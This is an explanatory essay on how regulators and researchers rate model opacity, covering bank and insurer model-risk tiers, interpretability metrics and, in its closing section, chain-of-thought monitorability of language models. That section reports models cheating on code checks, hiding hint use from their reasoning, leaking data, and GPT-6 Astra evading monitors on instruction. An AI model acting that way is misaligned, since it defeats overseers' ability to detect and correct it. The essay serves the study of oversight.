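| High materiality | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low materiality | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

Suppose the tiers carry these duties:

- In Tier 1, an independent team validates the model before use and every year afterwards, and builds a simpler rival to compare with it. A senior committee must approve the model.
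- In Tier 2, an independent team validates the model before use and every two years afterwards.
- In Tier 3, the developers test the model themselves. The bank lists it and checks once a year that it still performs well and that nobody has started using it for something else.

The bank has a simple capital model, a regression with six inputs that estimates losses on £20 billion of mortgages. If the model underestimates losses by one percentage point, the bank is £200 million short. The bank also has an opaque marketing model, a neural network with 300 inputs that picks 50,000 customers to receive a letter about savings accounts. The letters cost 50p each, so if all of them are wasted, the bank loses £25,000.

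The capital model goes into Tier 2 and the marketing model into Tier 3, so the model that anyone can read gets the closer review. Its validators could question each of the six coefficients, run the model on data from the last recession and compare its estimates with actual losses. The marketing model's developers could test it without looking inside the network, by also sending the letter to some randomly chosen customers and checking whether the customers the network chose respond more often. They would have the result within weeks.

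If the bank replaced the regression with a neural network, the capital model would move up to Tier 1. So opacity alone can raise a model's tier in this matrix, but only if the model is already material. Replacing the marketing network with a scorecard would not change the marketing model's tier.

Another bank might score both ratings from 1 to 3 and multiply them. The capital model would get 3 × 1 = 3 and the marketing model 1 × 3 = 3, so both would be in the same tier and get the same amount of validators' time. That seems hard to defend when one can lose the bank £200 million and the other £25,000, but SS1/23 doesn't clearly rule it out.

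The matrix also measures harm mainly from the bank's side. Suppose the network learned to skip older customers, who then kept their money in accounts that paid less interest. The bank might lose almost nothing, so the model would stay in Tier 3. SS1/23 does count legal breaches and damage to a bank's reputation as model risk, so a careful bank could notice the problem. American banks have less reason to look for it, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences.

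### Canada and Singapore leave the weights open

Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) applies to both banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. It requires each institution to develop its own scale for rating model risk. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, lists operational and financial impact among the quantitative factors, and model complexity and customer impact among the qualitative ones. Because customer impact is a factor, a model could get a high rating for harming customers even if the institution lost little.

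According to Blakes, another law firm, the rating determines how often and how deeply the institution reviews a model, how much it documents, how senior the approver must be, and whether it limits the model's use.

Opacity enters the rating through complexity, and an institution can let a high complexity score raise the rating by itself. Explainability also matters outside the rating. After institutions that commented on the draft asked for more guidance about explainability, OSFI added some to *Guideline E-23* for each stage of a model's life. OSFI's *Backgrounder* makes clear that the guideline doesn't ban any type of model.

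Two Canadian banks could rate identical models differently because each wrote its own scale, whereas Canadian federal departments all use one form with fixed points. A bank can fit its scale to its business, but outsiders will find it hard to compare ratings across banks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. It proposed that institutions rate their uses of AI on impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance means how much the institution depends on the AI and how much autonomy the AI has. Opacity falls mainly under complexity. The proposal sets no formula for combining the three ratings, so an institution could let high complexity alone raise the overall rating or require high impact as well.

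The separate rating for reliance is useful because a bank relies less on a neural network if a loan officer reconsiders every refusal than if the network refuses people automatically. The British ratings have no separate category for that difference. But a bank could claim low reliance even if its officers approved nearly everything the network recommended.

### Insurers and the people they insure

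American states regulate insurance separately. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings their regulators together, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and individual states can issue it. It expects an insurer's controls to match the risk that its AI systems pose to consumers. The insurer assesses that risk itself from five factors:

- the nature of the decision
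- the type and degree of possible harm
- how far people are involved in the final decision
- the "transparency and explainability of outcomes to the impacted consumer"
- how much the insurer relies on other companies' data and models

The fourth factor is how opaque a model is to the customer, whereas bank rules mostly concern whether the bank's own experts can follow it. A motor insurer's actuaries may understand every coefficient in a pricing formula, while the driver sees only that her premium went up. That formula would score poorly on the fourth factor, even though it would do well on a bank-style test of complexity. The insurer could reduce the opacity by telling her which facts raised the price, without changing the formula.

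The factor also concerns outcomes rather than models, so an insurer with a neural network might attach a post-hoc explanation tool and claim to have lowered the risk, even if its explanations were unreliable. The bulletin has no tiers or weights, so opacity can justify stronger controls but doesn't automatically trigger them.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The Act classes AI used to price life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion matters more for products such as car and home insurance.

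EIOPA expects insurers to first assess the risk of each use, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the data, the number of customers affected and how autonomously the system acts, and then to choose safeguards in proportion to that risk. Explainability matters mainly in the second step, as one of several safeguards insurers can combine. For example, if a claims model is hard to explain, the insurer might have staff review more of its decisions. The model's opacity would then increase human oversight without changing the insurer's assessment of the risk.

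### How much explanation, and for whom?

EIOPA also expects the explanation to suit its audience, since a customer and a supervisor need different things. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR, had worked this idea out in more detail in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2020). It describes four levels of explanation:

- Observation describes what the algorithm is for and how it works in general.
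- Justification gives the reasons for a result.
- Approximation gives a simplified account of how the model turns inputs into outputs.
- Replication lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour and check in detail that it works correctly.

The ACPR sets the level of explanation according to the audience and the risk. For a loan model, a refused applicant might get a justification of the decision, the bank's validators might get an approximation of the whole model, and an auditor who suspects serious errors might get everything needed to replicate it. For a low-risk marketing model, even validators might need only observation.

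Under this approach, the bank first works out what explanation it owes each person and then checks whether the model can provide it, whereas an opacity scale starts by rating the model and then sets how strictly to review it. A neural network may be acceptable where observation is enough. The four levels also address the problem that a system can be transparent to its developer but opaque to an applicant.

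But the highest level doesn't necessarily require the most readable model. An auditor with the code, the weights and the data could rerun a neural network, get the same scores, and still not know why one applicant did worse than another. Replication works well against secrecy and poor record-keeping, but it helps less with the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. The auditor may learn more about that opacity from an approximation, even though it ranks lower.

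### Why the rules fit complex models badly

The Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and helps supervisors around the world, examined rules on model risk in *Managing Explanations* (2025). Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues argue that many of these rules assume explainability but rarely mention it. If nobody can follow a model, a bank can't easily document why it works, have independent experts challenge its design or explain its limits to the board.

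Opacity can make the American idea of "effective challenge" hard to apply. Under SR 26-2, a model's critics should have the right expertise, be independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. A bank can hire such people, but if they can't follow a neural network, they may have nothing specific to criticise.

Banks might use post-hoc tools such as SHAP to explain opaque models, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted way to judge the explanations these tools produce.

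Under their suggested adjustments, supervisors could openly recognise that explainability and performance sometimes conflict, and let a bank use a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. This resembles Rudin's idea of comparing a black box with an interpretable alternative, but it gives the bank more freedom because the alternative doesn't have to be worse in every respect. As under her rule, someone would have to decide how much better the less explainable model must perform.

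For models that determine a bank's capital, the paper considers tighter limits: supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or impose an output floor. A floor stops a model from reducing the capital requirement too far below what a standard formula gives. International bank rules already set a floor at 72.5 percent of the standard figure for a bank's total risk-weighted assets. If a similar floor applied to a single portfolio for which the standard formula requires £100 million, a neural network that estimated £50 million would lower the requirement only to £72.5 million.

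In the earlier formula for undetected harm, p(1 − d)L, validation is meant to raise d, the share of errors that people catch. A floor limits L, the loss from an error they miss. A floor would work even if nobody could read the model, so it is attractive for the most opaque models. But it would also reduce the benefit when the network was right, and it has no obvious equivalent for a refused applicant.

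The paper also recommends that supervisors improve their own skills, since an examiner who doesn't understand post-hoc tools can't tell whether a bank is using them well.

### How banks apply the tiers

Evidence about how the tiers work in practice is thin and comes mostly from the firms themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms rated 62 percent of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16 percent as high. Only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI they used. Another 46 percent said they understood it partially, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

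Those figures suggest that many firms must rate a model's complexity without fully understanding the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may refuse to share their code or data, but it still expects banks to learn how vendor models work and to monitor the results. The Prudential Regulation Authority also accepts that vendors needn't disclose proprietary information, and it asks banks for enough documentation to validate their own use. Secrecy doesn't automatically raise a model's tier in either system.

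Banks also have a reason to put their models in low tiers, because lower tiers mean less work. To counter this, the British rules provide that validators should independently reassess each model's tier and that someone well informed should periodically review the whole approach. The regulator also planned to examine a sample of banks during the first year. These safeguards are better than those for the Canadian government form at Level I, where no outside expert has to check a department's answers.

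Still, the reassessment happens during validation, and a bank may validate its lowest tier least often. If it wrongly rates an opaque model as simple and unimportant, the mistake could go uncorrected longest. American banks face even less pressure to correct it, because each bank decides for itself which models are immaterial and supervisors have said they won't criticise banks for departing from the guidance.

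## Can opacity be measured well enough to rank methods?

The best-known ranking of AI methods by opacity is the chart of accuracy against interpretability that Rudin criticizes. It places decision trees near the interpretable end and neural networks near the opaque end. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included the chart in the announcement of its explainable AI programme.

Rudin also points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on either axis. A reader can't tell whether a neural network is twice or a hundred times as opaque as a decision tree, how big the tree is, or who is trying to understand the models. The chart illustrates a common opinion that may still be right, but a regulator needs something to measure to turn it into a rule.

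### How much work does an answer take?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used mathematics to check the common opinion that some classes of models are more interpretable than others. They call one class more interpretable than another if answering questions about its models' decisions takes less computation. The models they study take only yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

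Suppose a lender's scorecard gives 3 points for no recent missed payments, 2 for using less than half of the available credit, 2 for a credit history of over five years and 1 for a steady job. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. One applicant has a long history and a steady job, but she recently missed payments and uses most of her credit. She gets 3 points, and the lender refuses her. Barceló and colleagues study four questions that she or a reviewer could ask:

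- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? One fact is enough, because without the missed payments she would have 6 points.
- Does a particular set of facts guarantee the decision? Missed payments alone don't, since the other rows can still add up to 5. Missed payments and high credit use together do, because the remaining rows are worth only 3.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? It is those two facts, since no single fact is enough.
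- How many of the possible applicants who share certain facts would the lender approve? Of the eight possible applicants with missed payments, it would approve one.

Anyone can answer these questions for four rows. Barceló and colleagues worked out how the effort grows with model size in three classes: linear models, decision diagrams and multilayer networks. Linear models add up weighted inputs, as the scorecard does. Decision diagrams are flowcharts in which no path repeats a question, and decision trees are decision diagrams whose branches never rejoin. Multilayer networks are ordinary neural networks.

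| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Checking a set of facts | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest set of facts | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Counting approvals | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the hard questions, the work grows much faster in the worst cases with every known method, and most computer scientists doubt that a method without this problem exists. With 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are already about 1.1 trillion combinations to try. The names in brackets are standard classes of difficulty.

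Networks come last or tie for last on every question, which fits the chart, but the order of linear models and trees depends on the question. In a linear model, each fact contributes separately, so a computer can find the shortest reason by starting with the facts that count most heavily against the applicant. In a tree, the answers along her path guarantee the result, but some may be unnecessary because other branches end in the same result, so finding the shortest reason can mean trying a huge number of combinations.

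Counting the approved applicants is easier with a tree. A leaf that comes after three questions covers one-eighth of all possible applicants, so the computer only has to add up the shares of the leaves that approve. A linear model has no such shortcut. A regulator who cared most about short reasons would therefore rank linear models first, while one who cared most about calculating approval rates would prefer trees.

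But the case against a single ranking is weaker for real scorecards than for linear models in general. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes easy for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, but stays hard for a network with such weights. All four questions would therefore be easy to answer for the scorecards that Chi and Birbil describe, which have weights from −5 to 5.

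#### One applicant or all of them

A regulator may care less about one refusal than about how the whole model behaves. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that settles the decision for every possible applicant, so that a lender could ignore all the others. This task is easy for trees and hard for linear models, which reverses their order. For linear models, it is in the same complexity class as for neural networks.

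The scorecard shows why this can be difficult. Suppose the lender raises the pass mark from 5 to 7. The rows for payments, credit use and history can add up to 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7, but never 6. The extra point for a steady job therefore never changes a decision, although a reader would assume it could. To find this out, a reviewer has to know which totals are possible. Working that out can take a computer a very long time if the table is long and the weights are complicated, but it is quick if the points are small whole numbers.

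An applicant who wants a reason and an auditor who wants to know which features matter could rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily settle the ranking. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers statements such as "even if you had a longer credit history, we would still have refused you". These are easier to find for decision diagrams and linear models than for multilayer networks, but decision diagrams and linear models tie with each other.

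These results are also of little use for judging any particular model, because they describe how the work grows in the worst cases. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible applicants, so a computer could answer every question about it by running them all. Finding a short reason for a scorecard's decision counts as easy even when the scorecard has 1,000 rows, far more than a loan officer could keep track of.

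Barceló and colleagues do compare models within one class. Under some technical assumptions, finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result supports the idea that deeper networks are more opaque, but it doesn't help a bank choose between 6 layers and 8. They also say their notion of interpretability isn't definitive, partly because the results depend on which questions one picks.

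### Counting the parts

Counting what is in the model is simpler. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) notes that researchers often measure interpretability by size, for instance the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. Rudin considers sparsity useful for tabular data because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

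An auditor can check such counts easily, but they don't allow comparisons between methods. A tree has no coefficients, and a network has no rules. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl got around this by looking only at how a model's output responds to its inputs. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes their three measures:

- the number of features the model uses
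- the complexity of each feature's own effect, which is lower for a straight line than for a curve that rises, falls and rises again
- the strength of interactions, which is the share of the variation in the output that the features' separate effects can't explain

The measured strength of interactions depends on how the lender expresses the output. For example, a scorecard might start the logarithm of the odds of default at −3 and add 1 for missed payments and 1 for high credit use. On that scale the effects add up, so there is no interaction. If the lender expresses the same scores as probabilities, an applicant with neither problem has a 4.7 percent chance of default, an applicant with just one of them has an 11.9 percent chance, and an applicant with both has a 26.9 percent chance. Each problem alone adds 7.2 percentage points, but together they add 22.2. If the four groups of applicants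 are equally large, interactions account for about 6 percent of the variation in these probabilities.

There are also several competing methods for measuring interactions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes some that break down the model's average predictions, one based on its predictive performance, and one that extends SHAP. A regulator would have to choose a method and a scale, and either choice could change the ranking.

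#### A big tree and a tiny network

Even simple counts can reverse the order on DARPA's chart. Consider an invented decision tree that asks each applicant 12 yes-or-no questions and has 4,096 leaves, each with its own decision. Another lender uses a neural network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It has nine adjustable numbers, and it works like this:

- A = the applicant's credit use in percent, minus 50, or zero if that is negative
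- B = 5 minus the length of her credit history in years, or zero if that is negative
- score = 2A + 10B − 60

The lender refuses anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with 80 percent credit use and a 3-year history has A = 30 and B = 2, so her score is 60 + 20 − 60 = 20, and the lender refuses her.

A reviewer can describe the whole network in one sentence. An applicant loses 2 points for each percentage point of credit use above 50 and 10 points for each year of history short of five, and the lender refuses anyone who loses more than 60. Reading the tree once, at ten seconds per leaf, would take the reviewer more than 11 hours, and she would still have to remember thousands of leaves to say how credit use affects decisions in general.

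This network is unusually tidy. Training would probably produce awkward decimals and make both hidden units respond to both inputs. But with only two inputs, the reviewer could still draw the network's decisions on graph paper.

To work out a single applicant's result, the reviewer answers 12 questions with the tree or does about 15 steps of arithmetic and comparison with the network, counting the multiplications by zero and one. The tree therefore takes slightly fewer steps per decision, but the network is much smaller overall. Someone who has to explain one refusal could reasonably prefer the tree, while someone who has to approve the lender's policy should prefer the network.

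### Asking people to predict the model

Counting a model's parts is only an indirect way to measure whether people understand it. A more direct way is to test simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from its inputs. Such tests are needed because which models people can actually interpret "remains poorly understood" (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*).

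*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two such studies, each with 168 people recruited online. In one, people who worked in education saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail. In the other, people from the property industry saw models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

The interpretable models were a decision tree, with its diagram, and a linear regression, with its formula. The black box was a random forest, which some participants saw with SHAP explanations and others without. Everyone also saw an overview that showed how important each feature was to the model. Each person worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order, and did two tasks for each:

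- predict how the model would classify one student or house
- name the feature that was most important to the model overall

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, but results did differ between individual models. People were best at predicting the random forest's output, without SHAP in the education study and with SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the decision tree's most important feature. Many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the overview showed that others mattered more.

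The participants also rated how well they understood each system and how confusing it was. In both studies, they found the interpretable models more confusing. Overall, participants gave high confusion ratings about a third of the time. Bell and colleagues suggest that the tree diagram and the formula overloaded people with information, whereas a black box gave them less to be confused by.

This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a readable method is easier for its users to understand. But it doesn't show that random forests are as transparent as scorecards:

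- A teacher can often guess that a student with many absences and past failures will be flagged, whatever the model is. The prediction task therefore partly tests what people know about students. A fairer test would include cases where the model disagrees with common sense.
- Each person made one prediction per model, and each study used only four student or house profiles. Different profiles might have produced a different order.
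- Some participants misread the question about the most important feature and answered for the individual student or house.
- The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose people could really predict interpretable models 90 percent of the time and black boxes 80 percent. An experiment with two separate groups of 160 answers, the number that Bell and colleagues report for each type of model, would miss that difference more than a quarter of the time.

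The participants also spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey. A bank's validator might spend weeks on a model and could learn to use a formula that confused a teacher. The results therefore apply more to loan officers and caseworkers than to auditors. They don't cover neural networks, because none of the models was one.

Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing them, but less reliable. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image recognition, people rated their understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after doing a task. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw how well they had done. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

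### Scores built from expert opinion

Experts could judge the models instead. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, asked 20 of them to rate models that predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. The experts gave each model 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability, with 5 the worst. Atrey and colleagues divided each average rating by the highest that any model received, and did the same with the number of parameters. They then combined the results:

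score = 0.2 × simplicity + 0.2 × transparency + 0.2 × explainability + 0.4 × parameters

A higher score means a more opaque model. Logistic regression scored 0.22, naive Bayes 0.35, a support vector machine 0.45, a neural network 0.57 and BERT, a language model, 1.00. The order matches DARPA's chart, which isn't surprising, because the experts had presumably learned the common opinion.

The number of parameters, which seems to be the objective part of the score, noticeably affects only BERT's. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the neural network has 67,845, so parameters add 0.00015 to the network's score. If Atrey and colleagues had left BERT out, the network would have had the highest value on all four criteria, and its score would have risen from 0.57 to 1.00.

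The count of 67,845 parameters is also odd, because a network with the layers they describe has that many only if it has two inputs. If its inputs were counts of 5,000 different words, its first layer alone would need more than 2.5 million weights.

Other composite scores use different components. *Medical priority fusion* (2025) gives its own method for reading prenatal tests 80 percent for interpretability, with weights taken from surveys of physicians. One of the score's four components is how interpretable the probabilities from naive Bayes are, so it is unclear how a neural network could earn those points. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) combines simplicity with stability and predictive accuracy, so a model can score higher by making fewer mistakes, even if it is no easier to read. The analyst chooses the weights, and according to the paper,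 the score makes sense only within the set of algorithms being compared.

A regulator therefore couldn't set a limit of, say, 0.5 and apply it to every lender. An auditor could check the arithmetic, but a company that chose its own experts, weights and comparison models could get almost any score it wanted.

Atrey and colleagues quantified the axes of DARPA's chart. They plotted 26 combinations of models and found only a weak tendency for the more opaque ones to be more accurate. On reviews of office products, for example, a logistic regression using BERT's output got 59 percent of the ratings right, while a neural network using the same output got 54 percent.

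### What happens before the model

Those combinations raise another problem, because a system with a more readable model can get a higher opacity score. A model that predicts ratings needs a way to turn words into numbers. Atrey and colleagues give each way an opacity score, from 0.25 for simple word counts to 0.75 for Word2Vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers that a reader can't interpret. They then add up the scores for all the parts. A logistic regression is more readable than a neural network, but it gets 0.22 + 0.75 = 0.97 when it uses Word2Vec, while a neural network that uses word counts gets 0.57 + 0.25 = 0.82.

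The numbers are debatable, since the scores for the word methods come only from "established perceptions" in the field. But it makes sense to count the data processing, because a reviewer learns very little from being told that the 38th Word2Vec number has a coefficient of 1.4.

A lender could exploit a rule that rated only the final model. Suppose the lender replaces 300 facts about an applicant's bank transactions with one "spending stability" number from a neural network, and enters it as a single row in a scorecard. The scorecard is now shorter, and every structural measure of it improves. A reviewer can see that low spending stability took 20 points off the applicant's score, but not why the network rated the applicant's spending as unstable.

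Systems like this are common. Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021) say in *SMACE* that business decisions rarely depend on one model. A company typically feeds the predictions of several models into a set of rules. Popular explanation methods do poorly on these combined systems, for example by giving several features the same importance.

The opaque part of a system can also be the one that reads the application. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a system for deciding who is eligible for benefits. A language model reads the application and picks out facts such as income, residency and employment. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the facts affect each other's probabilities, then works out whether the applicant is eligible. An official could inspect every link in the diagram.

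Leonelli describes the step from language to the diagram as the most uncertain part of the design. The system can use the diagram to catch contradictory facts and have the language model recheck them. But if the language model wrongly records that someone still has a job, and nothing else in the claim conflicts with that, the official could follow clear reasoning to the wrong decision. A regulator who rated only the Bayesian network would call the system transparent despite this risk.

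### Ranking the method, the model or the understanding

A regulator would want a measure of opacity that agrees with other measures, that an outsider can check, and that covers the whole system. She would also need to know whose understanding of the system it reflects.

| Measure | Agreement with the others | Can an outsider check it? | Does it depend on the reader? | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
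| Computational difficulty | Puts networks last or equal last, as experts do | Yes, by checking the proofs | No | A whole class of models |
| Size and structure | Different counts can give opposite orders | Yes, with access to the model | No | Usually the final model |
| Predictions by people | Little sign of the usual order in Bell and colleagues' studies | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes | Whatever the tester includes |
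| Expert ratings | Follow the usual order | The arithmetic, but not the opinions | On the experts, not the users | The model, or a sum of its parts |

Ranking by method is the least reliable approach. There is good evidence that neural networks are harder to analyse, but it concerns the worst cases. The tiny network and the scorecard with the "spending stability" row show that a real system can be much easier or harder to understand than its label suggests. Trees and linear models have no stable order between them. A reviewer can still use a method's name to decide what evidence to ask for, such as a table of points or a test of post-hoc explanations, but the name is a poor basis for deciding how much scrutiny a system gets.

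Ranking individual models by their structure works better within a method than across methods. If two lenders use decision trees on the same raw data, an auditor can safely say that a tree with 8 leaves is easier to follow than one with 4,096. She has much less reason to claim that a tree with 200 leaves is easier to follow than a network with 159 adjustable numbers.

Demonstrated understanding is the best of these measures because opacity is about what a particular person can find out, and only this measure tests that person. It can also apply to any method and to a whole system. A regulator could give a bank's validators the original applications and ask them to predict the system's decisions. Starting from the original applications means the test includes the data processing. The regulator should choose the cases, because the bank could pick easy ones, and should include some where the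 system does something unexpected.

She would also need a comparison group that sees the applications but knows nothing about the model. If that group correctly predicts 70 percent of the decisions and the validators correctly predict 85 percent, studying the model has halved the mistakes. If both groups get 85 percent, the validators may only be using common sense.

The result would apply only to people like those who took the test. A bank whose validators did well would have to test its loan officers separately, and neither result would show what an applicant can understand. Someone who can predict a decision may still not know its causes or notice that it is wrong.

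Testing people is expensive too. To reliably detect a difference between 80 and 90 percent, a regulator would need about 200 independent answers for each system. Requiring that for a decision tree with 8 leaves would be wasteful. The regulator could exempt lenders that use very small models on plain data, and require the test from all other lenders whose decisions matter enough, whatever method they use.

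## Can large language models be ranked by opacity?

The measures that separate a small decision tree from a large one do little to distinguish between large language models, which are all neural networks with billions of parameters. Tutt would put them all in his "black box" category or higher, and a bank that rated its models for complexity would presumably rate them all high. A regulator who reserved the strictest review for the top category would have to apply it to all of them.

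Counting parameters isn't enough to rank large language models by opacity. If Atrey and colleagues had scored a model with 100 billion parameters alongside BERT, BERT's points for size would have fallen from 0.4 to about 0.0007, and size would have dominated any comparison between large models. But two models of the same size can differ a lot in what an overseer can find out about them, for example because only one writes out its reasoning in English.

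Researchers have suggested rating language models by how much readable reasoning they produce, by how much they could work out without producing any, or by how well their developers understand them.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which results move only upwards through the stack. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which then becomes part of the input.

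A transformer can't carry out a very long series of dependent steps in its layers alone. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out a chain of thought before they answer, and on hard enough problems some of the reasoning has to happen in that text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as a rare chance to oversee systems whose layers nobody can read. A second program, called a monitor, can read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack", which models have sometimes written before cheating on tasks.

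Suppose a lender asks such a model about the applicant with 80 percent credit use and a 3-year history. The model might write that her credit use is high, that her history is too short to outweigh it, and that the lender should refuse. Unlike a ranking from SHAP, this text comes before the answer and can influence it. But the decision is easy enough that the model could probably make it without writing anything, so the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

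Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its mere tendency to do so. The need is more reliable for monitoring, but it arises only in hard tasks. They think many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that takes planning and concealment, probably involve such tasks, but they don't claim that every dangerous action does. Even in a hard task, the written part of the reasoning could look harmless while the model computes the damaging part in its layers without writing it out.

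They also warn that ordinary development could make chains of thought less informative. Training a model only for correct answers does little to keep its reasoning in clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may produce reasoning that no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. A new architecture could remove the need for a model to write out its reasoning at all.

Korbak and colleagues propose that developers test monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They set no pass mark and treat monitorability as one factor in a broader judgement of risk, so a developer could accept a small loss of it in return for a model that behaved much better.

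### What a monitorability test measures

OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the testers compare that answer with the facts. A lender's version might include these questions:

- The testers add a note to the applicant's file saying that the branch manager would like a refusal, and the note changes the model's answer. Can the monitor tell that it did?
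- The model solves a repayment problem that has only two valid methods. Can the monitor tell which one it used?
- The model writes software for the lender and sometimes cheats to pass the checks on its code. Can the monitor tell on which runs it cheated?

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches times the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0.

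Like the tests in which people predict a model's output, these measure what an observer can find out. But the observer is usually another language model, so the score depends on both models. A better observer could raise the score even if the model being tested hadn't changed.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a less resource-intensive method, in which a capable language model grades chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A well-written false justification might score well on both.

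Different tests can also disagree about the same text. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. R1 seems the more transparent of the two on this test, but Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed on other measures.

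### How Astra compares with its predecessor

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, OpenAI announced that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the detailed results:

| What OpenAI measured | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Monitor reads only the chain of thought | Lower score at most lengths, with a smaller gap when both models write more |
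| Monitor reads only actions and final answers | Higher score |
| Monitor reads everything | Lower score at most lengths |
| Tasks the model can do with no chain of thought | Many more |
| Control over its own chain of thought | 60.9 percent, against 16.1 percent |

Most of the gap in the first row arises because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares longer chains of equal length. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare models at equal length or at the settings customers use. Customers' settings seem the better choice, because short or empty chains give a monitor less to read.

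Which of the two models is harder to monitor can also depend on whether the monitor reads the chain of thought or the final answer. In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought. An added piece of information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that information. Astra was easier to monitor from its final answers, which acknowledged the information more often than Sol's did.

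Some of Astra's better scores mean less than they appear to. In one test of whether a monitor could spot a leak of confidential figures, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol because it hid the leak less skilfully. In other tests, the monitor's suspicion of innocent runs lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

The last row of the table concerns whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text. In March 2026, OpenAI called it good news that models were bad at this, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The table's figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The figure for GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, was 1.7 percent, so a rating based on one generation of models can be badly out of date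 by the next.

Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety restrictions. It also added monitoring to all customer use in which Astra operates tools.

A later simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute casts doubt on whether more readable reasoning always helps. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. At least in this simulation, a scale that counted extra readable text as transparency would have favored the condition in which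 the reviewer missed more violations.

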